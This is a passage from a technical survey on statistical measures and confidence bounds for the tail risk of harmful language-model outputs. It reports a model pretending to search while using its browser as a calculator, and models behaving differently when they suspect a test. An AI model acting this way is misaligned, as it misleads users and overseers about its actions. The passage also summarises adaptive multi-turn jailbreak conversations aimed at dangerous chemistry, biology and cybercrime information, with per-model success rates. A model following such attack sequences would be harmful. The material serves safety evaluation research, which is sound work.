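For the assistant whose text and image each fail independently 0.6% of the time, the expectile at 0.99 is 0.374 for each part and 0.547 for the total. Since 0.547 is less than the sum of the two parts' expectiles, 0.748, the expectile satisfies subadditivity in this example, while the quantile did not.

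### Comparing rival estimates

A scoring function gives a penalty to an estimate x once an output of severity s has arrived. It has nothing to do with how a judge assigns severity. A measure is elicitable if some scoring function has its lowest expected penalty at the measure's true value and nowhere else. These penalties work at level 0.99:

| Measure | Penalty if s is above x | Penalty if s is below x | Coherent? |
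|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile | 0.99 × (s − x) | 0.01 × (x − s) | No |
| Expectile | 0.99 × (s − x)² | 0.01 × (x − s)² | Yes |
| CVaR | None exists for CVaR alone | None exists for CVaR alone | Yes |

The quantile's penalty identifies it only when the quantile is unique, as Nolde and Ziegel (2016) note in *Elicitability and backtesting*.

The mixed-traffic example shows why no penalty can always make CVaR the best estimate. Models A and B both had a CVaR of 0.5, so under such a penalty the estimate 0.5 would have the lowest expected penalty for each model. The expected penalty on an even mixture is the average of the two, so 0.5 would also be the best estimate for the mixture. But the mixture's CVaR is 0.625. *Coherence and elicitability* (Ziegel, 2013) gives the general form of this argument and credits it to Osband.

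Expectiles pass the same test. If two models have the same expectile, both satisfy the balance condition at that value, and so does any mixture of them. If their expectiles differ, the mixture's expectile lies between them. At level 0.99, the expectile is 0.5 for model A, 0.332 for model B and 0.498 for the even mixture.

CVaR is still elicitable jointly with the quantile, which means that a penalty can rank pairs of estimates. Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, give a family of such penalties. For a quantile estimate q and a positive CVaR estimate c, one version at level 0.99 is

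(1/c) × [q + (s − q)₊ / 0.01] + log c.

The expected value of the bracket is lowest when q is the true quantile, and it then equals the true CVaR. This leaves CVaR/c + log c, which is lowest when c equals CVaR. The penalty depends on both estimates, so one pair can have a lower penalty than another because of its quantile estimate, even if its CVaR estimate is worse.

To compare two estimates, an evaluator averages each one's penalty over held-out outputs, then divides the difference between the averages by its standard error. Fissler and colleagues used this approach in a simulation of 250 observations, repeated 10,000 times. They found it had an advantage over conventional tests, which check only whether one set of estimates is consistent with the data. Those tests accepted a crude model even though a better-informed one was available.

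Such comparisons need many outputs when harms are rare. Suppose one team correctly estimates the running example's expectile at 0.228 and another estimates it at 0.1. Their expected penalties are 0.00165 and 0.00204. The evaluator would need about 2,500 independent held-out outputs before the expected difference was twice its standard error. These outputs must come from the reference distribution, because on failures collected by a red team, the estimate that best fitted the red team's search would receive the lowest penalty.

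The choice of penalty can also affect which of two imperfect estimates scores better, because each elicitable measure has many valid scoring functions. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) shows that, for both quantiles and expectiles, every valid scoring function is a mixture of simple ones that each correspond to a single threshold. An evaluator can therefore plot each estimate's average penalty at every threshold. If one estimate's penalty is never higher than the other's, that estimate does at least as well under every valid scoring function.

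### The uniqueness theorem

Among risk measures that depend only on the distribution of scores, only expectiles at levels of at least 0.5 are both coherent and elicitable. Ziegel's proof begins with distributions that have two possible values. A coherent measure of such a distribution is a weighted average of the two values. Elicitability requires that mixing two distributions with the same risk leaves the risk unchanged. If the worse value has probability p, its weight must therefore be p / (p + C(1 − p)) for some constant C. Setting C = (1 − t)/t, where t is the expectile's level, gives the pass/fail formula. Ziegel then shows that the expectile is the only coherent and elicitable measure that matches this formula on two-value distributions.

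*On elicitable risk measures* (Bellini and Bignozzi, 2015) reached the same conclusion under weak technical assumptions about the scoring function. *Risk Measures with the CxLS property* (Delbaen, Bellini and colleagues, 2014) confirmed it by characterising a wider class of measures that behave well under mixing.

The theorem is a weaker reason to abandon CVaR than it may seem. An evaluator who reports a quantile alongside CVaR can already compare estimates with the joint penalty. Emmer and colleagues also point out that elicitability matters for comparing estimates but isn't needed to check a single one. They suggest testing CVaR through the average of four quantiles, which at level 0.99 are the quantiles at 0.99, 0.9925, 0.995 and 0.9975. This works poorly on a severity scale with few levels. In the running example the four quantiles are 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, so their average is 0.3, well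 below the true CVaR of 0.44.

### Expectiles and distortion risk measures

Apart from the mean, no expectile is a distortion risk measure. For a pass/fail score with failure rate u, a distortion measure equals g(u), so an expectile that was one would need the pass/fail formula as its g. At level 0.99, this gives g(0.02) = 0.669, g(0.005) = 0.332 and g(0.001) = 0.090. For the running example, the measure would then be

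0.2 × 0.669 + 0.4 × 0.332 + 0.4 × 0.090 = 0.303.

The actual expectile is 0.228, so no distortion function can reproduce it. *Distortion Risk Measures and Elicitability* (2014) gives the general result that, among distortion measures, essentially only the mean and the quantiles can be elicitable.

The difference matters when harms occur together. Suppose that in the running example, text accounts for the first 0.2 of each output's severity and an image for anything beyond that. The CVaRs of the two parts at 0.99 are 0.2 and 0.24, which add up to the total's CVaR of 0.44. The expectiles are 0.134 and 0.159, which add up to 0.293, but the total's expectile is 0.228. The image is never harmful unless the text is too, yet a reader could take the gap as a sign that the two risks partly offset each other. Emmer and colleagues warn that expectiles can hide concentrations of risk in this way.

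Expectiles remain closely related to CVaR. Ziegel shows that each expectile is the largest of a family of weighted averages of the mean and CVaR at different levels. For the 0.99 expectile in the running example, the largest average puts a weight of 0.671 on the mean and 0.329 on the CVaR of the worst 0.5% of outputs, which is 0.68. The result is again 0.228. Readers can therefore work out the expectile themselves if a developer publishes the mean and CVaR at many levels.

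### Objections to expectiles

Critics often complain that the level t is harder to explain than CVaR's because it isn't a share of outputs. The conversion between expectile and quantile levels also depends on the distribution. Nolde and Ziegel note that for a standard normal distribution, an expectile level of 0.99855 roughly matches the 0.99-quantile. In the running example, the matching expectile level is 0.988.

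*An Efficient Hybrid Approach of Quantile and Expectile Regression* (2025) describes expectiles as quantiles that replace the number of observations with distance. At level 0.99, 99% of the total distance between the outputs and the expectile comes from outputs below it. In finance, this split is a ratio of gains to losses, and Fernandes and colleagues cite an interpretation of the expectile as the capital needed to make that ratio high enough. This interpretation doesn't carry over well to harmful outputs, because a harmless answer does not offset a dangerous one.

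The expectile also depends on the whole distribution, including the harmless outputs. Fernandes and colleagues consider this an advantage, since estimates of quantiles and CVaR ignore the shape of the distribution below the cutoff. In safety evaluations it can be a drawback. Suppose a new judge scores harmless outputs 0.05 instead of 0 and keeps all other scores the same. In the running example, the quantile and CVaR at 0.99 don't change, but the expectile rises from 0.228 to 0.261. A reader who saw only the expectile might conclude that severe harm had become more common.

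False alarms at the top of the scale have a larger effect. The judge in the earlier example wrongly gives the top score to one in a thousand of the other outputs, which raises the expectile by 21%, from 0.228 to 0.276, and CVaR by 18%, from 0.44 to 0.52. The quantile stays at 0.2. Emmer and colleagues cite a limit on this sensitivity. If judge errors change scores by an average of d, the expectile at level 0.99 changes by at most 99d. The equivalent limit for CVaR is 100d, so switching from CVaR to an expectile gives almost no extra protection against these errors.

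Emmer and colleagues are not very concerned about sensitivity to extreme values, because large losses in finance and insurance are real events and insurers may record large claims more accurately than small ones. Their reasoning is weaker for AI evaluations, where a top score may be the judge's mistake. Having people review every top-scored output would help, and is usually feasible because there are few of them.

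Expectiles also depend on the choice of severity scale. In the running example, the expectile at 0.99 is 0.174 with the clinical experts' numbers for the four levels and 0.290 with equal spacing.

Emmer and colleagues conclude that CVaR is the best of the standard measures in practice, and that the evidence doesn't justify replacing it with expectiles. Fernandes and colleagues are more favourable to expectiles. In cryptocurrency markets, they found that prediction intervals at the 1% level were 11.4% to 50.9% wider for quantiles than for expectiles, and 122.1% to 183.9% wider for CVaR. Part of this advantage may come from comparing the measures at the same nominal level, since an expectile of market returns usually describes a milder loss than the quantile or CVaR at that level.

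CVaR seems a better default than expectiles for a published safety figure. Its level is easier to explain, it ignores changes among the harmless outcomes that make up most of the distribution, and estimates of it can be compared on held-out data if the evaluator also reports the quantile. Expectiles are more attractive when a computer has to update a risk estimate many times and nobody needs to interpret the level.

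### Expectiles in AI research

Reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error to earn rewards or avoid costs, fits that description. In *Reinforcement learning with an expectile-based objective*, Patel, Gupte and colleagues (2026) trained programs to minimise an expectile of total cost instead of the mean. They illustrate the effect with a choice between two actions. The first has a mean cost of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the second has a mean cost of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4. With two steps left, the program chooses the first action at expectile levels up to 0.76 and the second, less variable action from 0.77 upwards. In simulated robot-control tasks, they report higher average rewards and lower variance than with the mean, CVaR or a combination of mean and variance.

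Luo and Delage (2026), in *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR*, use elicitability directly. Their program keeps an estimate of the risk that follows each action. After each step, it moves the estimate towards the observed result, using one weight for results above the estimate and another for results below. For CVaR, it must also learn a quantile, which it updates faster than the risk estimate. Both versions learned cautious behaviour in test problems where Luo and Delage could check what a cautious program should do.

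Some uses of expectiles in this field are not about risk. Patel and colleagues describe an earlier method, IQL, that learns from a fixed set of recorded actions. It uses a high expectile to approximate the value of the best available action, but its objective is the average reward. In *Risk-Aware Information Theory*, Tembine (2026) replaces averages with expectiles in the standard measures of information and suggests applications to safe autonomous systems, but the results are mathematical.

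Neither these papers nor the language-model studies by Nitsure, Abhishek, Pan and their colleagues use an expectile as a headline figure for how harmful a deployed model's outputs are. An evaluator who published an expectile would therefore have no figures from this work to compare it with.

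## Confidence intervals when samples are independent

All the intervals in this section assume that outputs are sampled independently from the reference distribution. Most of the statistics are then old and simple, but they often require more outputs than evaluators collect.

### Failure rates

Suppose a tester finds k failures in n outputs. The upper end of the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is the failure rate at which the probability of k or fewer failures is 2.5%. The lower end is the rate at which the probability of k or more failures is 2.5%. For three failures in 3,000 outputs, the interval is 0.02% to 0.29%, as quoted earlier. Across repeated samples, the interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, for any sample size and any true rate.

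If the tester finds no failures, only the upper limit matters. A failure rate of p produces n clean outputs in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives a 95% upper limit of p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very close to 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three. A run of 3,000 clean outputs supports a claim that the failure rate is below 0.1%, and a claim that it is below one in a million needs about three million.

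In the running example, roughly 5% of samples of 3,000 contain no output of severity 1.0. The exact upper limit for these samples is 0.0998%, just below the true rate of 0.1%. A 95% limit can fall below the true rate in up to 5% of samples.

The interval accounts only for random sampling error, not for the judge's mistakes. Repeated answers to one query also don't count as independent draws from a population of queries, but a tester can avoid this problem by limiting the claim to that query. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) does this by bounding the chance of a harmful output on one fixed prompt, where the only randomness is in the model's output.

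### Quantiles

Sorted scores give a confidence interval for a quantile, whatever the shape of the distribution. The chance that a single output scores below the 0.99-quantile is at most 0.99, so the chance that all n independent outputs do is at most 0.99ⁿ. When 0.99ⁿ is 5% or less, the largest score in the sample is a 95% upper confidence bound on the quantile.

| Quantile level | Outputs needed for the largest score to be a 95% upper bound |
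|---|---|
| 0.9 | 29 |
| 0.99 | 299 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 |
| 0.9999 | 29,956 |

If a sample is too small for its largest score to bound a quantile with the required confidence, the only safe upper bound is the top of the severity scale. For example, the largest of 1,000 independent scores is guaranteed only a 63% chance of reaching the 0.999-quantile.

With more outputs than the minimum, the tester can use a lower-ranked score as the upper bound. For the 0.99-quantile and 1,000 outputs, this is the fifth-largest score. It falls below the quantile only if four or fewer outputs score at or above the quantile, which happens at most 2.9% of the time. The sixth-largest score would fall below it up to 6.6% of the time, which is too often. In the running example, the fifth-largest score is 0.6 in about 56% of samples and 0.2, the true value, in nearly all the others.

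### Distortion risk measures

The natural estimate of a distortion risk measure replaces the unknown quantiles with the sorted scores s₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ s₍ₙ₎:

estimate = W₁s₍₁₎ + W₂s₍₂₎ + … + Wₙs₍ₙ₎,

where Wᵢ is the area under the weight function w between (i − 1)/n and i/n. For CVaR at 0.99 with 1,000 outputs, the ten largest scores each get a weight of 0.1 and the rest get nothing, so the estimate is the average of the top ten.

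In *Conformal Tail Risk Control*, Chen and colleagues give a standard error for any measure of this kind with bounded weights. It is σ/√n, where

σ² = ∫∫ w(F(x)) w(F(y)) [F(min(x, y)) − F(x)F(y)] dx dy

and F is the distribution function, which the evaluator estimates from the sample. The paper also prints this formula as a sum over sorted scores, but that version leaves out the gaps between successive scores, so anyone writing code should start from the integral. The requirement of bounded weights excludes both the Wang transform and the proportional-hazards transform in the earlier table, because their weights grow without limit towards the worst outputs.

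For CVaR at level p, the formula becomes much simpler. The evaluator raises every score below the estimated p-quantile to that quantile, takes the variance of the results, and computes

standard error = √(variance / n) / (1 − p).

In the running example at level 0.99, the quantile is 0.2. After the change, severity is 0.2 with probability 0.995, 0.6 with probability 0.004 and 1.0 with probability 0.001. The variance is 0.00127, so with 1,000 outputs the standard error is √(0.00127 / 1,000) / 0.01, or about 0.113. The usual margin of 1.96 standard errors is then about 0.22, half the true CVaR of 0.44. The evaluator would need about 4,900 outputs to reduce the margin to 0.1.

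Chen and colleagues assume continuous scores, but the severity scores here have only four levels. The CVaR formula still applies in large samples because the 0.99-quantile is unique, at a severity of 0.2. It would fail at level 0.995, where the quantile is not unique.

A bigger problem is that a sample of 1,000 outputs contains only about five with severity above 0.2, and 37% of samples contain none with severity 1.0. Suppose a sample has three outputs at 0.6 and none at 1.0. The estimated CVaR is 0.32 and the estimated standard error is 0.069, so the one-sided 95% upper bound is 0.32 + 1.645 × 0.069 = 0.434, which is below the true CVaR. The absence of outputs at 1.0 makes both the estimate too low and the margin too narrow. Across all samples of 1,000, the upper bound reaches the true CVaR only about 83% of the time.

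### Expectiles

The standard error of an expectile comes from its balance condition. For an expectile e at level t, define the imbalance of an output with severity s as

I = t(s − e) if s is above e, and I = −(1 − t)(e − s) otherwise.

The imbalance averages zero at the true expectile. In a sample the average is slightly off, and the estimate has to move to restore the balance. How far it moves depends on how quickly the average imbalance changes with e. Holzmann and Klar (2015), in *Expectile Asymptotics*, prove that in large samples

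standard error = √(E[I²] / n) / [t(1 − F(e)) + (1 − t)F(e)].

In the running example at level 0.99, E[I²] is 0.00113 and the denominator is 0.99 × 0.005 + 0.01 × 0.995 = 0.0149, so with 1,000 outputs the expectile's standard error is about 0.071. This is smaller than CVaR's 0.113, but the expectile itself is also smaller. As a share of the true value, the standard error is 31% for the expectile and 26% for CVaR, so the expectile is no easier to estimate. Its upper bound depends on the same few severe outputs as CVaR's, and its coverage is no better.

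Holzmann and Klar also show that the errors don't follow a normal distribution if some outputs score exactly e. This can happen when only a few scores are possible, but not when scores are continuous. In the running example, the expectile is exactly 0.2 at a level of about 0.988. The sample expectile's upward errors are then typically nearly twice as large as its downward errors, so a symmetric interval is wrong on both sides. Holzmann and Klar confirmed the effect in a simulation with three possible scores and 500 observations per sample.

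The normal approximation also requires scores with finite variance. Severity scores between 0 and 1 always meet this condition, but financial damages might not, in which case the estimate approaches the true expectile more slowly.

### One band for every measure

Instead of a separate interval for each measure, an evaluator can put a band around the whole distribution function. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality limits how far the observed distribution function can rise above the true one at any severity. With 95% confidence, the gap is at most

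√(ln(1/0.05) / (2n)),

which is 0.039 for 1,000 outputs.

The evaluator then works out the worst distribution the band allows. It has the highest exceedance probability at every severity, so its quantile, CVaR and expectile are all at least as high as those of the true distribution. Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022) prove this for every weighted average of quantiles in *Quantile Risk Control*. It also holds for expectiles, because they satisfy monotonicity. The band covers all the measures at once, so the evaluator can choose the measure after seeing the data.

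In the worst distribution within the confidence band, 3.9% of outputs move from the bottom of the severity scale to the top. In a sample where each severity occurs exactly as often as expected, the share of outputs with severity 1.0 would rise from 0.1% to 3.97%. The worst 1% of outputs would then all score 1.0, so the bound on CVaR at 0.99 is 1, which every system satisfies. The bound on the expectile is 0.80. The evaluator needs about 15,000 outputs to reduce the width of the band to 0.01.

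This method needs a known maximum score because it places the extra 3.9% of probability there. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) derives bounds on CVaR directly from the DKW band when scores are bounded. On a scale such as SHARP's log-risk, whose maximum depends on a tiny constant in the formula, that constant would largely determine the bound.

The DKW band is also the same width everywhere, although the observed share of outputs above a high severity varies much less from sample to sample than the share above the median. A Berk–Jones band accounts for this by being narrower in the tail than in the middle. If the scores are continuous, the true distribution function at the i-th smallest of n scores follows a known beta distribution, whatever the system. The evaluator uses this distribution to set a limit at each sorted score with the same small chance of error, chosen so that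 all the limits hold together 95% of the time. Snell and colleagues also propose a version that tightens the bound on CVaR by ignoring the lower part of the distribution.

When the scale has only a few levels, there is a simpler option. A four-level scale has three exceedance probabilities, so the evaluator can compute a Clopper–Pearson upper limit for each and allow each a third of the 5% error. The limits then hold together at least 95% of the time. Here are the upper bounds from the same sample of 1,000:

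| Measure at 0.99 | True value | Own method | DKW band | Berk–Jones band (approximate) | Three Clopper–Pearson limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| CVaR | 0.44 | 0.63 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Expectile | 0.228 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.44 |

The lower figures for CVaR and the expectile under "own method" come from the normal approximation, whose coverage here is well below 95%. The three Clopper–Pearson limits are the better choice for a safety claim, even though a CVaR bound of 0.84 is weak. If 1,000 outputs can't support a stronger claim, making one would require more outputs.

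### Where the bootstrap fails

The bootstrap is a popular way to get an interval without a formula. The evaluator draws n scores at random from the sample, with replacement, recomputes the risk measure, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results approximates the sampling error.

The bootstrap works well for averages and for quantiles near the middle of the distribution, but no resample can contain a score worse than the worst one in the original sample. If there are no failures in 3,000 outputs, every resample has a failure rate of zero, so the upper end of the interval is also zero, whereas the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.1%. In the running example, 37% of samples contain no output of severity 1.0, and their bootstrap intervals for CVaR never go above 0.6.

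The bootstrap is unreliable for extreme quantiles even when the sample contains severe outputs. About 63% of resamples include the largest score, so their maximum equals the original sample's. The estimated error in the maximum is therefore zero in those resamples, and collecting more outputs doesn't fix this.

The reliability of a bootstrap confidence interval for a tail quantile depends on how many outputs lie in the tail. Chen and colleagues use the bootstrap for quantiles at levels up to 0.9, with thousands of prompts, so hundreds of prompts lie beyond each quantile. With 1,000 outputs, about one would lie beyond the quantile at level 0.999.

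### Conformal tail risk control

An upper bound can also help decide which answers a model may give. Chen and colleagues use one to set their filter's machine-score threshold so that the tail risk of the answers that pass, as rated by humans, stays below a target.

The table shows how the method works, and which steps depend on independent prompts.

| What the evaluator does | Needs independent prompts? |
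|---|---|
| Draws n prompts from the reference distribution | Yes |
| Samples many answers to each prompt and keeps a varied set of good-quality ones, the candidate set | No |
| Collects a human rating and a machine score for each candidate | No, but the machine scorer's training must be independent of these data |
| For each possible threshold, removes candidates whose machine score reaches it and records the highest human rating among the rest | No |
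| Estimates the chosen risk measure from these highest ratings, one per prompt | Yes |
| Adds 1.645 standard errors to get a 95% upper bound | Yes |
| Chooses the highest threshold at which this bound, and the bound at every lower threshold, meets the target | Yes, because the choice relies on the upper bounds |
| In use, samples answers to a new prompt until one scores below the threshold | The new prompt must come from the same distribution |

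Suppose a prompt has three candidate answers with machine scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 and human ratings of 0, 0.4 and 0.2. The method records the highest human rating among the candidates that remain at a given threshold. At a threshold of 0.2, only the first remains, so the method records 0. At 0.5, the first two remain and it records 0.4. At 0.8, all three remain and it still records 0.4. If no candidate remains, the model declines to answer and the method records 0. The method is valid even when the machine score ranks answers badly, as it does here, because the evaluator measures risk using the human ratings.

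Raising the threshold can only add candidates, so the highest rating and the true risk never fall. Chen and colleagues assume that the risk rises continuously and therefore crosses the target at a single threshold. The method can choose too high a threshold only if the upper bound at that crossing point is below the true risk, which should happen 5% of the time. The evaluator can therefore try hundreds of thresholds without correcting for multiple comparisons.

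The risk measure for the filtered answers is then at or below the target with probability at least 95%. Chen and colleagues describe their guarantee as valid for finite samples, but their theorem for this version holds only in the limit as the number of prompts grows. Versions that use DKW or Berk–Jones bands have a finite-sample guarantee but give a lower threshold.

There is also a small gap between the theorem and the suggested use of the filter, because the theorem covers answers from the candidate set, whereas a deployed system keeps sampling until something passes. A prompt that almost never yields a passing answer would often have an empty candidate set during calibration and count as zero risk, but in deployment it would eventually get an answer. The system could close this gap by using the same checks and limit on attempts as in calibration, and declining to answer if nothing passes.

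Chen and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of openings that can lead a model to write toxic text. They sampled 40 answers to each prompt from Llama 2 7B and kept up to 32 in each candidate set. They used 60% of the prompts to choose the threshold and the other 40% to check the result. The targets ranged from 0.15 to 0.35, for both quantiles and CVaR at levels 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9.

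The "human" ratings of these answers came from Detoxify, an automated toxicity classifier, rather than from people. The machine scores came from copies of Detoxify that Chen and colleagues had retrained on biased data. The rank correlations between the two sets of scores were 0.57, 0.68 and 0.78. This setup made it easy to vary how much the scores disagreed, but it leaves out the inconsistency of real raters.

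All three versions kept the average CVaR on the held-out prompts below the target. The version with the standard error came closest to the target and needed the fewest samples per answer, followed by Berk–Jones and then DKW. The standard-error version's advantage grew with the level because of the width of the DKW band. With 6,000 prompts, the band that Chen and colleagues use is 0.0175 wide, so the bound treats an extra 1.75% of prompts as having the worst possible answers. That is 3.5% of the worst half of prompts but 17.5% of the worst tenth. At level 0.99, it would exceed the whole tail.

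Better agreement between the machine and "human" scores also reduced the number of samples needed. The experiments are weaker evidence for the 95% confidence level, because Chen and colleagues repeated the random split only 15 times, or three times for Berk–Jones, which is too few to tell 95% coverage from 85%. Even at level 0.9, about 600 of the calibration prompts lie in the tail, so the results provide little reassurance about much rarer harms.

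The guarantee no longer applies if the prompts change after calibration. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, presented at ICML 2026, addresses this with a method that adjusts how conservative it is as new data arrive. The method controls the tail risk a system accumulates over time, even when inputs are adversarial, but this is different from estimating the risk for a fixed population.

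### OpenAI's deployment simulation

A developer with records of real conversations can come close to sampling from those a new model will have after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took random conversations from an earlier OpenAI model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about the use of a tool. The share of replies showing each kind of misbehaviour is a forecast of its rate after release. OpenAI now uses the method in its safety reviews alongside red-teaming and targeted tests.

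Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with the actual rates in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations across four releases. The two had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For disallowed content whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, while a standard test built from prompts that had caused trouble before did so in seven.

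The simulation did less well against the assumption that rates would stay the same as the previous model's. For GPT-5.4, it was more accurate than that assumption in 11 of 20 categories and no better on average. It was more accurate than the test built from troublesome prompts, but the evidence for this weakened from p = 0.006 to p = 0.047 when Williams and colleagues corrected an error that had made that test look worse than it was. They made the correction after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat the final result as confirmatory.

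A confidence interval accounts for sampling error, but not for differences between a simulated environment and the real one. In the largest error Williams and colleagues report, the simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The real rate was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times as high. If the forecast used all of the roughly 200,000 conversations from the previous model, the upper limit of its 95% Clopper–Pearson interval would be about 4.4 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to such differences, and estimate that the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 without them.

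The forecasts' accuracy also depends on the population sampled. The conversations exclude business customers, direct access by software developers and anything with an attached file, so the forecasts describe only part of ChatGPT's traffic. When Williams and colleagues started from WildChat, a public set of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the typical error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and a larger sample from WildChat would not have fixed this.

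The number of conversations limits how rare a behaviour the method can detect. Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 real conversations to look for new kinds of misbehaviour after GPT-5.4's release. They assumed that the audit would notice anything that occurred at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new kinds. To keep the total chance of a miss at 5%, they allowed 0.5% for each kind. To meet that limit, a behaviour has to occur about 20 times on average in a sample of this size, which is a rate of 0.00286%, or one in 35,000. They found nothing new above that rate.

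The rule of three would give a limit about seven times lower for a behaviour with no occurrences in 700,000 conversations. But it assumes that the auditor would recognise a single case, which is a strong assumption when nobody knows what to look for. Even ten cases may not be enough for the auditor to notice the behaviour. The only evidence of the audit's sensitivity is that it would have caught the calculator behaviour in an earlier model, and that behaviour was fairly common.

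A simulation of the same size has the same limit. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of including such a failure. Using the rule of three to claim that the rate is lower than one in ten million would require 30 million simulated conversations without a failure.

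Models that suspect they are being tested may behave differently than they do in real use, which is a reason to test them with realistic conversations. A detector classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, but 5.38% of real conversations.

### Certified risk in conversations

Outside researchers rarely have access to a company's traffic, but they can define their own population. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, did this for conversations in which someone gradually approaches a dangerous request. For each of 68 harmful goals in chemistry, biology and cybercrime, they generated 100 related but less harmful questions and linked those with similar meanings.

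A fixed random rule then produces five-question conversations. One version of the rule picks questions at random and puts a jailbreak in front of each with probability 0.2. Another follows links between related questions, and a variant of it always ends close to the harmful goal. An adaptive version moves towards the goal when the model answers and tends to back away when the model refuses. For each goal and each version, Wang and colleagues sampled 50 conversations, used GPT-4o to judge whether any reply revealed the dangerous information, and computed a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval.

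These are the median lower and upper limits for the cybercrime goals:

| Model | Random, with jailbreaks | Linked questions | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0.0–7.1% | 0.1–10.6% | 0.0–7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5% | 12.3–37.1% | 19.5–46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4% | 22.9–50.8% | 31.8–60.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.4–66.3% | 26.4–54.8% | 39.3–68.2% |
| Mistral Large | 65.2–89.2% | 40.3–69.1% | 56.5–83.0% |
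| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5% | 47.2–75.3% | 54.3–81.3% |

The differences between models are clear despite the wide intervals, and DeepSeek-R1 is clearly riskier than Claude Sonnet 4 under every rule. But no single figure describes a model, because the estimate also depends on the rule. Claude's median lower limit is about seven times as high under the adaptive rule as under the random one. Adapting to refusals may not explain much of that increase, since linked questions that always ended close to the harmful goal gave Claude the same median limits as the adaptive rule (19.5% and 46.7%), even though they were not adapted to its replies.

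Fifty conversations can be enough to show that a model is dangerous, but they are too few to show that it is safe. Even with no failures, the upper limit is 7.1%, as it was for Nova Premier. Wang and colleagues chose 50 because the intervals seemed to stabilise around there, but the width keeps shrinking roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, so 200 conversations would about halve it. Each limit in the table is a median across 40 goals, and the 95% confidence applies to the interval for each goal, not to the medians.

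The 50 conversations are independent samples even though the rule for choosing questions is adaptive. The questions within a conversation depend on the model's earlier replies, but each conversation counts as one sample and starts afresh under the same rule. The Clopper–Pearson interval therefore applies to an attacker who follows that rule and learns nothing from one conversation to the next. If the attacker carried a successful line of questioning into the next conversation, the results would no longer be independent, and the interval's coverage would no longer be guaranteed.

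## Extrapolating beyond the worst output observed

The rule of three implies that a test that finds no failures can't rule out failures much rarer than one in the number of outputs tested, and a deployment can be thousands of times larger than the test. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, imagine a chat model that, on one prompt in a hundred million, is likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A million-prompt test would most likely miss such prompts, but a deployment of ten billion prompts would include about a hundred of them. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, likewise expect events that nobody saw during development to become prominent in deployment.

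Evaluators use extrapolation to try to estimate such risks from a test of ordinary size. They measure how quickly results become rarer towards the worst one observed, then extend that pattern on the assumption that it continues. The confidence intervals for independent samples do not depend on that assumption.

An evaluator can't extrapolate from the four severity levels of the running example. If a sample has outputs at 0.2 and 0.6 but none at 1.0, the counts at the lower levels don't determine how common the top level is. Extrapolation needs a continuous score that rises as the system gets closer to failing, even when it doesn't fail.

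### Three shapes of tail

The average of many independent draws roughly follows a normal distribution, almost regardless of the distribution the draws come from. Extreme value theory gives a similar result for the largest draw. Under broad conditions, and after suitable rescaling, its distribution approaches one of three types: Fréchet for heavy tails, Gumbel for tails that thin roughly exponentially, and Weibull for tails with a hard upper limit.

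In practice, evaluators often use every score above a high threshold u instead of only the largest. The excess is the amount by which a score passes u. If the threshold is high enough, the excesses approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, for which

P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ), or e^(−y/σ) when ξ = 0.

The scale σ sets the tail's spread, and the tail index ξ sets its shape. If 5% of outputs score above the threshold and σ is 1, only one output in a million would exceed the threshold by more than the amount in the last column of the table.

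| Tail index | Type | Tail | One-in-a-million excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | Weibull | Stops at an excess of 5 | 4.4 |
| 0 | Gumbel | Exponential | 10.8 |
| 0.2 | Fréchet | Heavy, follows a power law | 38.5 |

Small differences in the index therefore matter a great deal, and the index is hard to estimate. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) gives the standard error of the estimated index in large samples as (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of scores above the threshold. With 1,000 outputs, k is 50. If the estimated index is 0, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.28 to 0.28, and the one-in-a-million excess could be anywhere from 3.4 to 70.

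Lowering the threshold gives more scores to work with, but *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) warns that the generalised Pareto approximation may not hold there. If the tail's index is 1 or above, its mean is infinite, and so is CVaR.

### Forecasting the riskiest query

Jones and colleagues extrapolate the elicitation probability, the chance that a given query produces the behaviour in question. This is a continuous score, and it can be above zero for a query that has never produced a failure. Their method has four steps:

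1. Draw m queries from the reference distribution and estimate the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p and has no upper limit.
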